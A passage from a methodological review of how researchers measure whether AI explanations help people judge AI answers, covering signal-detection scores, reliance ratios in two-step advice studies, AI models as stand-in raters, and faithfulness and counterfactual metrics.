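Some researchers instead use a measure called A′, which does not start from normal curves. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality of Explainable Recommender Systems* (Son and Bolton, 2025) uses it to score the statements inside explanations, but the formula works equally well for people's judgments. In the exam experiment, A′ is 0.68 for the trace, 0.67 for two-sided explanations, 0.65 for one-sided explanations, 0.63 for the summary and 0.56 for the answer alone. The ranking is the same as for d′, which is mildly reassuring. However, Robson and colleagues note that other researchers dispute whether A′ is free of assumptions about the curves.

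Small numbers of judgments cause a different problem. In the exam experiment, anyone who accepted all four correct answers has an H of 100%, and $z(100\%)$ is infinite. Even if everyone who read the trace had probabilities of accepting correct and incorrect answers equal to the group's average H and F, about four in ten would by chance have accepted all or none of the correct answers, or all or none of the incorrect ones.

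The usual solution is to adjust the counts slightly. One method adds 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total:

$$H^* = \frac{\text{correct answers accepted} + 0.5}{\text{correct answers} + 1}$$

The same correction applies to F. Someone who accepts all four correct answers then has an H of 4.5/5, or 90%, and someone who judges all eight answers correctly has a d′ of 2.56. Another method changes only shares of 0% or 100%, replacing four out of four with 3.5 out of 4, and gives the person who judges all eight correctly a d′ of 2.30. With so few answers, the choice of correction determines the highest d′ a person can get.

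The table for the exam experiment avoids these corrections by pooling everyone's judgments within each group, but pooling can lower d′ when people have different thresholds for accepting an answer. For example, two people might each have a d′ of 1. The trusting one accepts 93% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones, while the suspicious one accepts 31% and 7%. Together they accept 62% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.62. If thresholds vary more from person to person with one kind of explanation than with another, the pooled scores can differ even when individual skill is the same.

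Researchers can calculate d′ for the whole sample and for each participant, then compare the results. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, did this to check whether some participants did better than the near-chance pooled result suggested. The comparison works best when each participant makes many judgments. With four answers of each kind, individual scores are too imprecise to show much.

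Confidence ratings can help when the bell curves are unequal. Robson and colleagues asked people to rate each pair of fingerprints from 1 (sure they were different) to 12 (sure they were the same), which shows what H and F would be at many thresholds instead of one. Plotting H against F for each threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. This area measures discrimination without assuming anything about the bell curves' shape or width. Palod and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each judgment, so the same analysis of their data could show whether the trace was as informative as two-sided explanations.

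## Comparing decisions before and after the advice

A person who accepts a correct AI answer may have already reached the same answer alone. H counts this the same as when the AI changed the person's mind, and F does the same for wrong answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the difference matters, especially ethically. AI advice does harm when it leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, whereas it only fails to help a doctor who would have missed the cancer anyway.

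In a two-step procedure common in this research, a person decides alone, then sees the AI answer and makes a final decision. The procedure comes from research on how people use human advisers. Testing an explanation still requires a comparison group that sees the AI answer without the explanation.

### Eight combinations

The first decision, the AI answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis set out three schemes for labelling them:

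| First decision | AI answer | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
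| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the first decision. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, covers only the cases where just one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first. The dominance view labels all eight combinations by whether the result was good or bad, and uses "over-reliance" for any switch to the AI's answer, even one that corrects a mistake.

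The term "over-reliance" can therefore describe very different behaviour. The traditional view applies it when someone makes a mistake, sees the AI make the same mistake and sticks with it. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula for over-reliance that counts only cases where people changed a correct first decision to a wrong one, which doesn't match the traditional column. Anyone comparing over-reliance between studies should check the formulas first.

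Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, for two reasons. If the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on their own judgment or the AI's, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. If the person abandons it, the final decision follows neither their first decision nor the advice, so Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration rather than reliance.

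This reasoning works best when there are only two options. With four, a person might first choose B, see the AI choose A and stick with B, even though the right answer is C. The person and the AI disagreed, but the table puts this case in the same row as cases where both chose the same wrong answer.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues turn their four labels into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and a correct AI answer in which the person switches to the AI's answer:

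$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first decision and a wrong AI answer in which the person holds firm:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{incorrect AI reliance}}$$

(Raees and Papangelis print the second formula with the same numerator and denominator, which would make it 100% for everyone.)

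Within these cases, relative AI reliance is the same as H, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus F. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will average 30% relative AI reliance and 70% relative self-reliance. The two add up to 100% at any rate of random switching, so a higher total means people have some ability to tell when the AI is right. As with balanced accuracy, the total also depends on how readily they switch, and d′ can separate this readiness from their ability.

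The ratios can show which kind of decision an explanation affects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) summarises a 200-person experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations that pointed out important features raised relative AI reliance but made no detectable difference to relative self-reliance. Casolin and colleagues' own study of 274 people found no benefit from any style of explanation compared with the AI answer alone. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to follow wrong answers, although they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

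### A worked example

Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets without explanations, the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's first decision was wrong, and in 13% the AI was wrong and the person's first decision was right. As the previous section reported, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the first group of cases and 20% of the second. Relative AI reliance was therefore 34%, and relative self-reliance was 80%, the share of the second group in which people kept their correct decision.

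The table applies these figures to 1,000 cases. Like the model by Berger and colleagues, it assumes that people never change their answer when the AI gives the same one.

| First decision | AI answer | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 210 | 71 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 130 | 104 | 26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 0 | 100 |
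| Total | | 1,000 | 735 | 265 |

People were right in 69% of their first decisions and 73.5% of their final ones, so the advice helped. But they would have reached 77% by always following the AI.

People seldom changed their minds, which is mostly why the two ratios make them appear good at resisting bad advice and bad at taking good advice. They switched in 97 of 340 disagreements, or 29%. If they had chosen those 97 cases at random, their relative self-reliance would still have been about 71%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad accounts for only about nine points of the 80%.

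When the AI is usually right, sticking stubbornly to a first decision causes more errors than it prevents, because advice against that decision is more often right than wrong. Raising relative AI reliance by ten points would add 21 right decisions per 1,000 cases, while raising relative self-reliance by the same amount would add 13. An explanation that made people more suspicious of the AI could improve relative self-reliance and still make their decisions worse.

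However, the AI's overall accuracy overstates the case for switching. When the AI disagreed with people, it was right only 62% of the time (210 out of 340), because people also got many of its right answers. If people and the AI had been equally accurate, the AI would have been right in half of their disagreements.

Unlike the ratios, H and F make people look far too deferential, because they include answers people had already chosen before seeing the AI's advice. People ended up with 82% of the AI's correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones, but they had already chosen most of these themselves, including 100 of the 126 wrong ones. The traditional view would count 126 cases of over-reliance and 139 of under-reliance, which makes the two problems look about equally common. In the appropriateness view, people wrongly gave in to the AI only 26 times and wrongly resisted it 139 times.

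However, neither ratio includes the 100 shared mistakes, which are 38% of all the final mistakes. An explanation might help most in these cases, for example by revealing a faulty step that the person had also taken. Researchers who use the ratios should therefore also report how often people correct a mistake they share with the AI.

The 34% figure may also be too low. In four of the ten datasets, one group decided alone and a different group saw the advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how many people switched by comparing the two groups. Where everyone in the first group already agreed with the AI, they recorded a switching rate of zero, although nobody had an opposing answer to change.

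### Agreement and switching rates

Many studies report simpler figures. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the worked example, the agreement rate is 76% and the switching rate is 29%.

The agreement and switching rates don't depend on whether the AI was right, so they would be the same whether all 97 switches had been to correct answers or to wrong ones. If all had been to correct answers, relative AI reliance would be 46%, relative self-reliance would be 100%, and people would be right 78.7% of the time. If all had been to wrong answers, the ratios would be 0% and 25%, and people would be right 59.3% of the time.

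The switching rate is still useful for describing how much people rely on the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance this way and object to judging it by whether the AI turned out to be right. If people in the worked example knew only that the AI was right in 62% of disagreements, their best strategy would be to switch every time. Their relative self-reliance would then be zero, which looks terrible even though they chose the best strategy available.

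Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first decision and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers. Let $R$ be the ideal decision-maker's average payoff, $B$ the real people's average payoff, and $R^m$ the best possible payoff for someone who switches exactly as often as they do. The total loss is then

$$R - B = (R - R^m) + (R^m - B)$$

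The first part is the loss from switching too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from switching in the wrong cases. An explanation could reduce either loss.

### Showing the explanation after the prediction

The two-step procedure measures the combined effect of everything shown in the second step. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen and colleagues added a third step to separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. They gave 27 students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with a missing panel and eight candidates to fill it. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction.

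| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation, which didn't improve accuracy further. No group had a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so part of the small rise in confidence may come from having more time to think. The order could also hide a benefit of the explanation, because people had already decided whether to accept the prediction before the explanation appeared, and they may not have wanted to change their minds again.

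An appendix reports on 206 cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's. The published percentages fit 108 cases in which the AI was right and 98 in which it was wrong. In the 108 cases, the first answer must have been wrong, so the share of right answers afterwards is the relative AI reliance. It was 64.8% after the prediction and 62.0% after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time after each. The 33.7% isn't relative self-reliance because, with eight options, many of the first answers could have been wrong too.

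The students had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but it was right in only 52% of these disagreements. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their first answer, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident.

### When explanations come with the prediction

Cohen and colleagues also ran two larger studies in which people saw the AI's prediction, together with any explanation, before making a decision. The AI was right on six of ten problems in each study. The researchers measured accuracy, how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and how often people found the right answer when the AI was wrong. They call this last measure error recovery. It resembles relative self-reliance, but it also includes people who would have started with a wrong answer.

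The first of these studies gave similar puzzles to 100 people in five groups. The group without AI help was right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups shown an AI prediction were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Adding explanations, heatmaps or a list of each option's probability did not detectably improve on the prediction alone. Error recovery was 16.2% with the language model's explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, but this difference may be due to chance. The groups also saw different sets of puzzles, because the predictions came from two models and the researchers chose puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

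The other study used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and had 80 participants in four groups. Here the language model's explanations were clearly better than the other formats:

| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy (%) | Correct AI answers chosen (%) | Error recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |
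| Expert's explanation | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Probabilities | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

People with these explanations were also the only group to do better than the AI alone. Greater deference can't account for this, because it would have led them to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than that of people who saw only the prediction, with 16 points coming from choosing more of the AI's correct answers and 8 from correcting more of its mistakes. These explanations also got the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, although the differences in trust could be due to chance. The highest-rated explanations can therefore also be the most helpful.

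Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Their prompt may also have mattered, because it asked the model for a sentence or two about each of the four options. If participants saw all of these, they could compare the options instead of reading a case for only one. This would make the explanations more like the two-sided ones in the exam experiment.

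The result for error recovery is less certain than the one for accuracy. It is based on only four questions, and the paper gives the same test statistic for both measures, so one of them is probably a copying error. The study also had no group without AI help, so we can't tell how many people would have got those four questions right on their own.

### How the first decision affects the second

Asking for a first decision can change the behaviour researchers want to measure, because people may give too much weight to an answer they have already committed to. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates depended slightly more on their own first estimate than on the AI's recommendation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians have sometimes moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when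 they strongly disagreed with it at first.

Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a second person, who had seen neither answer, broke the tie whenever a person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to give up their own answer to do so. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for the people who received advice. These figures give a d′ of 0.48 for the tiebreakers and 0.43 for the people who received advice. The tiebreakers were therefore only slightly better at telling when the AI was right, and their main advantage was that they had no first decision to defend.

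This system was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 points. But it needs a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases.

A first decision can also make people use the AI more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles with intuitive but wrong answers. People got 33.0% of the answers right without help and 48.8% when they could consult ChatGPT from the start. When they could first try each puzzle alone, 66.7% of their final answers were right, and they used about twice as many ChatGPT prompts per person. Trying a puzzle first may have made them realize it was harder than it looked. ChatGPT's answers were always right, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a first attempt helps people reject wrong ones.

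Researchers can weaken the first decision's influence on the second by leaving time between them. In two of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, doctors diagnosed growths in videos of the bowel without advice, then diagnosed the same videos with advice at least two weeks later. But people don't always give the same answer twice. If there are two options and someone changes a fifth of their answers for no particular reason, their relative AI reliance will be 20% and their relative self-reliance 80%, even if they ignore the AI. A control group that decides twice without advice would show how often people change their answers anyway.

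### Few usable cases

The ratios use only part of the data, sometimes a very small part. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented disease from 40 images of cartoon creatures, once alone and once with AI advice. The AI was wrong on only 12 images, and relative self-reliance counts only the ones the person got right alone. For someone who gets two-thirds right alone, that leaves eight images, so a single decision changes the ratio by 12.5 percentage points.

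One group expected a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. Its median relative self-reliance was 33%, compared with 42% in the other group, a difference just small enough to be due to chance. Its median relative AI reliance was 67%, compared with 61%. In both groups, the two medians add up to about 100%, as they would if people had switched at random.

In the exam experiment, the ratios would have been almost useless because each participant saw only four wrong AI answers. If everyone had first guessed at random among four options, nearly a third of participants would have had no correct first decision to keep or abandon, and a group of 25 would have had only about 25 correct first decisions in total. Two groups would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

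Cohen and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their staged study by ending each block of puzzles after the fourth disagreement or the eighth puzzle, whichever came first. This rule saves participants from working through many puzzles on which they agree with the AI, but it doesn't ensure that the AI is wrong in enough of the disagreements.

### When people see the AI answer first

People often consult a chatbot before making any decision of their own. A student who can't start on an integral, for example, will paste it in and read the reply. The two ratios may not describe this student well, because they come from an experiment in which people decide before seeing the advice. They are more relevant to a clinic where doctors must record a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

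For situations like the student's, researchers can have a separate group work without AI help. Comparing the groups shows how the AI answer changes accuracy on average, but not which people it corrected and which it misled. A better design would be to ask a random half of the participants for a first decision. If explanations had the same effect on final decisions in both halves, researchers could be more confident that the ratios from the half that made a first decision also apply to people who see the AI answer right away.

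## Scores computed without human participants

All the measures described so far need human participants, and recruiting them takes time and money every time a developer changes the explanations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for explainability keywords found 18,254 papers, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a human study. The share is probably higher among papers that propose or compare explanations, because a keyword search also finds papers that only mention them.

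The usual alternative to a study with human participants is an automatic score, which is inexpensive and reproducible. These scores are useful only if the explanations that score well also help people.

### Ratings from AI models

The simplest way to replace human participants is to have a language model fill in the questionnaire. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) told a model to play a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. Its ratings correlated fairly strongly with people's (0.69), though the researchers don't treat them as a direct substitute for human ratings. Even a model that reproduced people's ratings perfectly would reproduce their weaknesses. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), for example, both people and AI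 models gave higher ratings to longer explanations.

AI raters also have their own faults. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of software failures, AI raters passed about 90% of explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%. Using several AI raters may not help. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three of them were consistent with one another, but their scores followed a pattern the models shared rather than human judgment.

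The wording of the question put to AI raters matters a lot. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) is about explanations of why a system denied a request. Each denial had several reasons, so an explanation could name a true reason but omit another that would still block the request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three AI raters gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Given one explanation whose advice would work and one whose advice would not, these ratings would favour the one that worked only 56% to 62% of the time. When the raters were asked whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed, that figure rose to 97% and 92% for two of them, but was only 67% for the third.

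### Balanced verifiability

For judging AI answers, the equivalent question is whether the answer is correct. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use it to calculate a score called balanced verifiability. A rater judges each AI answer without an explanation, and a rater also judges it with one. The verdicts without explanations sort the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was correct and whether the rater judged it rightly. For each group, Zhu and colleagues then work out the share of right verdicts with the explanation. The score is the plain average of the four shares:

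$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}} + v_{\text{correct, rejected}} + v_{\text{correct, accepted}}\right)$$

The table shows the score for two simple strategies, and for AI raters judging two models' answers to grade-school mathematics problems.

| AI answer and verdict without explanation | Accept everything (%) | Repeat the earlier verdict (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
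|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | 0 | 59.5 | 7.3 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 100 | 76.4 | 26.3 |
| Correct, rejected | 100 | 0 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| Correct, accepted | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 99.1 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 80.4 | 56.9 |

Accepting everything scores 0.5 however often the AI is right. So does ignoring the explanation and repeating the earlier verdict, and so does guessing.

But the score can exceed 0.5 even when the explanation has no effect. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time and makes different random mistakes on each occasion. Without any help from the explanation, this rater will be right about 80% of the time in every group on the second occasion, which gives a score of about 0.8. So the score is better for comparing two sets of explanations than for measuring how much either set helps. Like balanced accuracy, it also depends on how readily the rater accepts answers.

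### A check with 19 students

Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters. They also recruited 19 university students, who had passed a test of checking AI solutions, to find out whether the models judge as people do. The students judged answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems, with up to four minutes for each and no scratch paper. Each student saw eight answers with explanations and eight without.

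The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. These percentages are consistent with 127 and 123 correct judgments out of 152, a difference of only four. Unlike the participants Palod and colleagues looked for, the students could already check most answers themselves, so the results provide little evidence about people who need an explanation.

The table compares the students with the AI raters, which either gave a verdict immediately or reasoned briefly first. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

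| Setting for AI raters | AI raters right (%) | Students right (%) | Kappa | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, immediate verdict | 55.0 | 83.6 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| No explanation, reasoning first | 85.0 | 83.6 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Explanation, immediate verdict | 84.8 | 80.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Explanation, reasoning first | 90.8 | 80.9 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as high, but two raters who are both usually right will often agree even if they make completely different mistakes. If one is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, and each accepts half of the answers, unrelated mistakes give

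$$\kappa = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

This figure is very close to the actual agreement in three of the four settings. In the fourth, with explanations and immediate verdicts, actual agreement is a little higher, but the difference is small for a study of this size. The check shows that the AI raters were about as accurate as the students, but gives hardly any evidence that the same explanations mislead both. When AI raters stand in for people, being misled by the same things matters more than being similarly accurate.

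### Different settings with and without explanations

Zhu and colleagues let the AI raters reason when there was no explanation but required an immediate verdict when there was one, because the raters agreed best with the students under these settings. The choice is reasonable because a student who sees only an answer has to work on the problem, while one who also sees a solution can just read it.

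However, the comparison then changes both whether raters see an explanation and whether they reason before giving a verdict, and the choice of settings largely determines the result. When raters give immediate verdicts in both cases, explanations seem to raise their accuracy by 30 points, from 55.0% to 84.8%. When they reason in both cases, the gain is 6 points. With the settings Zhu and colleagues chose, there is no gain.

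Scores also depend on how capable the rater is. When Hong and Roth had AI models predict GPT-4's and other models' answers to altered questions, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for a weaker rater and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The people in their study gained two points. Part of the gap may arise because the AI raters could apparently decline to guess, so an explanation could raise their score just by prompting them to attempt more questions. On one type of yes/no question, the weaker rater was right 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

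### Better models with lower scores

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability. DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9% of the grade-school problems right and Llama 3.1 8B got 77.9%, but raters were far worse at catching DeepSeek's mistakes (see the table above). A greater willingness among raters to accept DeepSeek's answers can't fully explain this, because d′ is 1.93 for Llama and 0.93 for DeepSeek. These values use the average of the two groups of correct answers as H and the average of the two groups of wrong answers as F.

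The pattern has exceptions. On the competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest verifiability (0.833). A strong model solves the easy problems, so its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot whatever explanation comes with them, especially for raters weaker than the model. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each set, so a model that is right 98% of the time would give only about four wrong answers, and these would determine half of its score. A couple of errors in the answer key could change the result. Comparing different explanations of the same wrong answers would be a better test.

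In Zhu and colleagues' tables, verifiability rose by 5 to 13 points between the basic and final versions of two models in all eight comparisons, although they write that it changed little over the later stages of training. For the Tulu model on grade-school problems, the average share of correct answers that raters accepted rose from 67% to 94%, while the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 80% to 74%. Zhu and colleagues are right to worry about that fall, but it does not show that the explanations became no more useful overall.

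### AI models as participants

AI models can also stand in for participants in a whole experiment. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models that can read text and images adapted versions of the tasks from five human studies. They then checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, without expecting the scores themselves to match. They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the amount by which the model's result differs from it. The model is sure to put explanations $i$ and $j$ in the right order if

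$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

In the study closest to judging AI answers, people predicted whether someone's income was above \$50,000. They did best when they saw the AI's prediction with two similar examples, worse without any AI help, and worst when the prediction came with the features that had influenced it. The rankings from all 14 models correlated positively with this order, but so do half of all possible rankings of three conditions. Only four models matched the order exactly, and about two would have done so by guessing. Even an exact match would not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the comparison group had no AI advice.

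The stand-ins did worse on some other tasks. When the models had to identify someone's profession from a short biography, they were so accurate on their own that explanations could improve their accuracy only slightly, and Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. In another study, healthcare professionals had tried to improve a diabetes prediction system by editing its training data. Two Claude models that had matched the human order exactly on the income task mostly reversed it here (correlation −0.5). The differences between the human groups were small, and the models often misread the data or made poor use of earlier attempts.

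Across 26 comparisons, more models got the order right when the difference between the human groups was larger, which fits the inequality. Stand-ins are therefore least reliable for choosing between explanations that are similarly good, a choice developers often face. Collecting more responses from the model doesn't solve this. With 100 responses, about 93% of comparisons came out the same way as in the full data, but a model's ranking can be stable and still differ from people's. Kenny and colleagues recommend using stand-ins alongside user tests, for instance to decide which explanations to test with people.

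### Faithful explanations and human understanding

Other automatic scores measure the explanation itself, and faithfulness is one of the most common. If an explanation highlights features, researchers can remove those features and see how much the AI's output changes. With artificial data, where researchers know which features determine the answer, they can measure how much the highlighted features overlap with the ones that do. The same explanation can score well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

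*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested whether people benefit from more faithful explanations. Its 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would label each of a series of jagged curves A or B. The label depended on a small peak or valley hidden among random ups and downs, and a highlighted region showed where to look. For one group, this region was in exactly the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct region. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

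| Overlap (%) | Right predictions (%) | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% clearly made predictions worse, but reducing it further to 55% made little difference. The experiment was too small to settle whether 85% is worse than 100%. Raising a faithfulness score from 55% to 70% might therefore not help users.

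Even perfect highlights helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others scored close to chance. About half of the 23 couldn't describe the rule correctly. They may have learned to use the highlights without understanding the AI, or found the rule hard to put into words.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were only weakly correlated with how often they predicted correctly. Averaged over the four groups, none of the five correlations was above 0.24. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.43 when the highlights were perfect and mostly near zero otherwise. With 55% overlap, participants predicted barely better than chance, but 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

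### Why faithfulness may not improve decisions

The simulated AI was always right, so an explanation that was true of the AI was also true of the task. With a real system, an explanation can be true of the AI but not of the task, and it can make people's decisions worse even if they understand it perfectly. Suppose an image classifier relies on irrelevant scenery for 40% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and the explanation always reveals this. A person who rejects every answer based on scenery will accept 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this person will judge 60% of its answers correctly, compared with 90% for someone who accepts everything. A developer could still use the same explanations to find the fault and retrain the system.

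An unfaithful explanation can support a correct answer, as the one-sided explanation of the integral did, but it can also reveal that an answer is wrong. A model's argument for option B must contain an error, which a reader who knows calculus may spot even if the system that chose B made a different mistake.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that unfaithful text can expose errors. They had a model compare an answer with several alternative answers to the same problem, then rewrite its explanation to point out possible errors. The new text did not come from the process that produced the answer, so it was no more faithful to that process. Yet on grade-school problems answered by the Tulu model, it helped AI raters catch more errors. Of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation, the raters caught 42% with the original explanation and 61% with the new one. Rewriting the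 explanation in a simpler style, without adding information, lowered the share to 33%. The method still needs testing on people.

### Formulas for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the AI's answer. For example, a system might have classified a mushroom as edible if it had not smelled fishy. Researchers have proposed many formulas for scoring such explanations. If $x$ is the original case, with $d$ features, and $x'$ is the altered one, two of the simplest are

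$$\text{sparsity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}(x_i \ne x'_i), \qquad \text{proximity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - x'_i|.$$

Sparsity counts the features that change, and proximity adds up the sizes of the changes. Lower is supposed to be better for both. A more complicated formula, the trust score, has nothing to do with anyone's trust. It compares the altered case with real cases:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

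A high value means that the altered case looks like a typical member of its new class.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such scores with ratings from 167 people. The participants rated 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a detectable correlation with the average rating, and it was weak (0.31). The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

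The results also varied by topic. For mushrooms, several scores, including sparsity and proximity, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). Liedeker and colleagues take this to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, some scores correlated positively, and for heart disease there was no clear relationship. But the directions are uncertain, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on the published scale, and the researchers don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, people preferred more changes to the mushrooms. The overall correlations would be just as weak either way.

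Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating every time. In their main example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best result accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings, but luck probably contributed to it because they made so many attempts. With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships within a subject. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any formula could predict their ratings.

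The study is good evidence against using these formulas to predict which explanations people will like. It doesn't show whether the formulas predict which explanations help people decide, because it didn't compare the scores with anyone's decisions. Ratings are a doubtful measure of that help. In the decision experiment with photographs of meals, a formula that matched people's ratings perfectly would have given the ingredient lists the best score, even though people accepted more wrong answers when they saw those lists.

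## The value of an explanation for a particular decision

Whether an explanation is worth showing depends on what people have to decide and how much they already know, but formulas such as sparsity and proximity take neither into account. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves the payoff of people's decisions.

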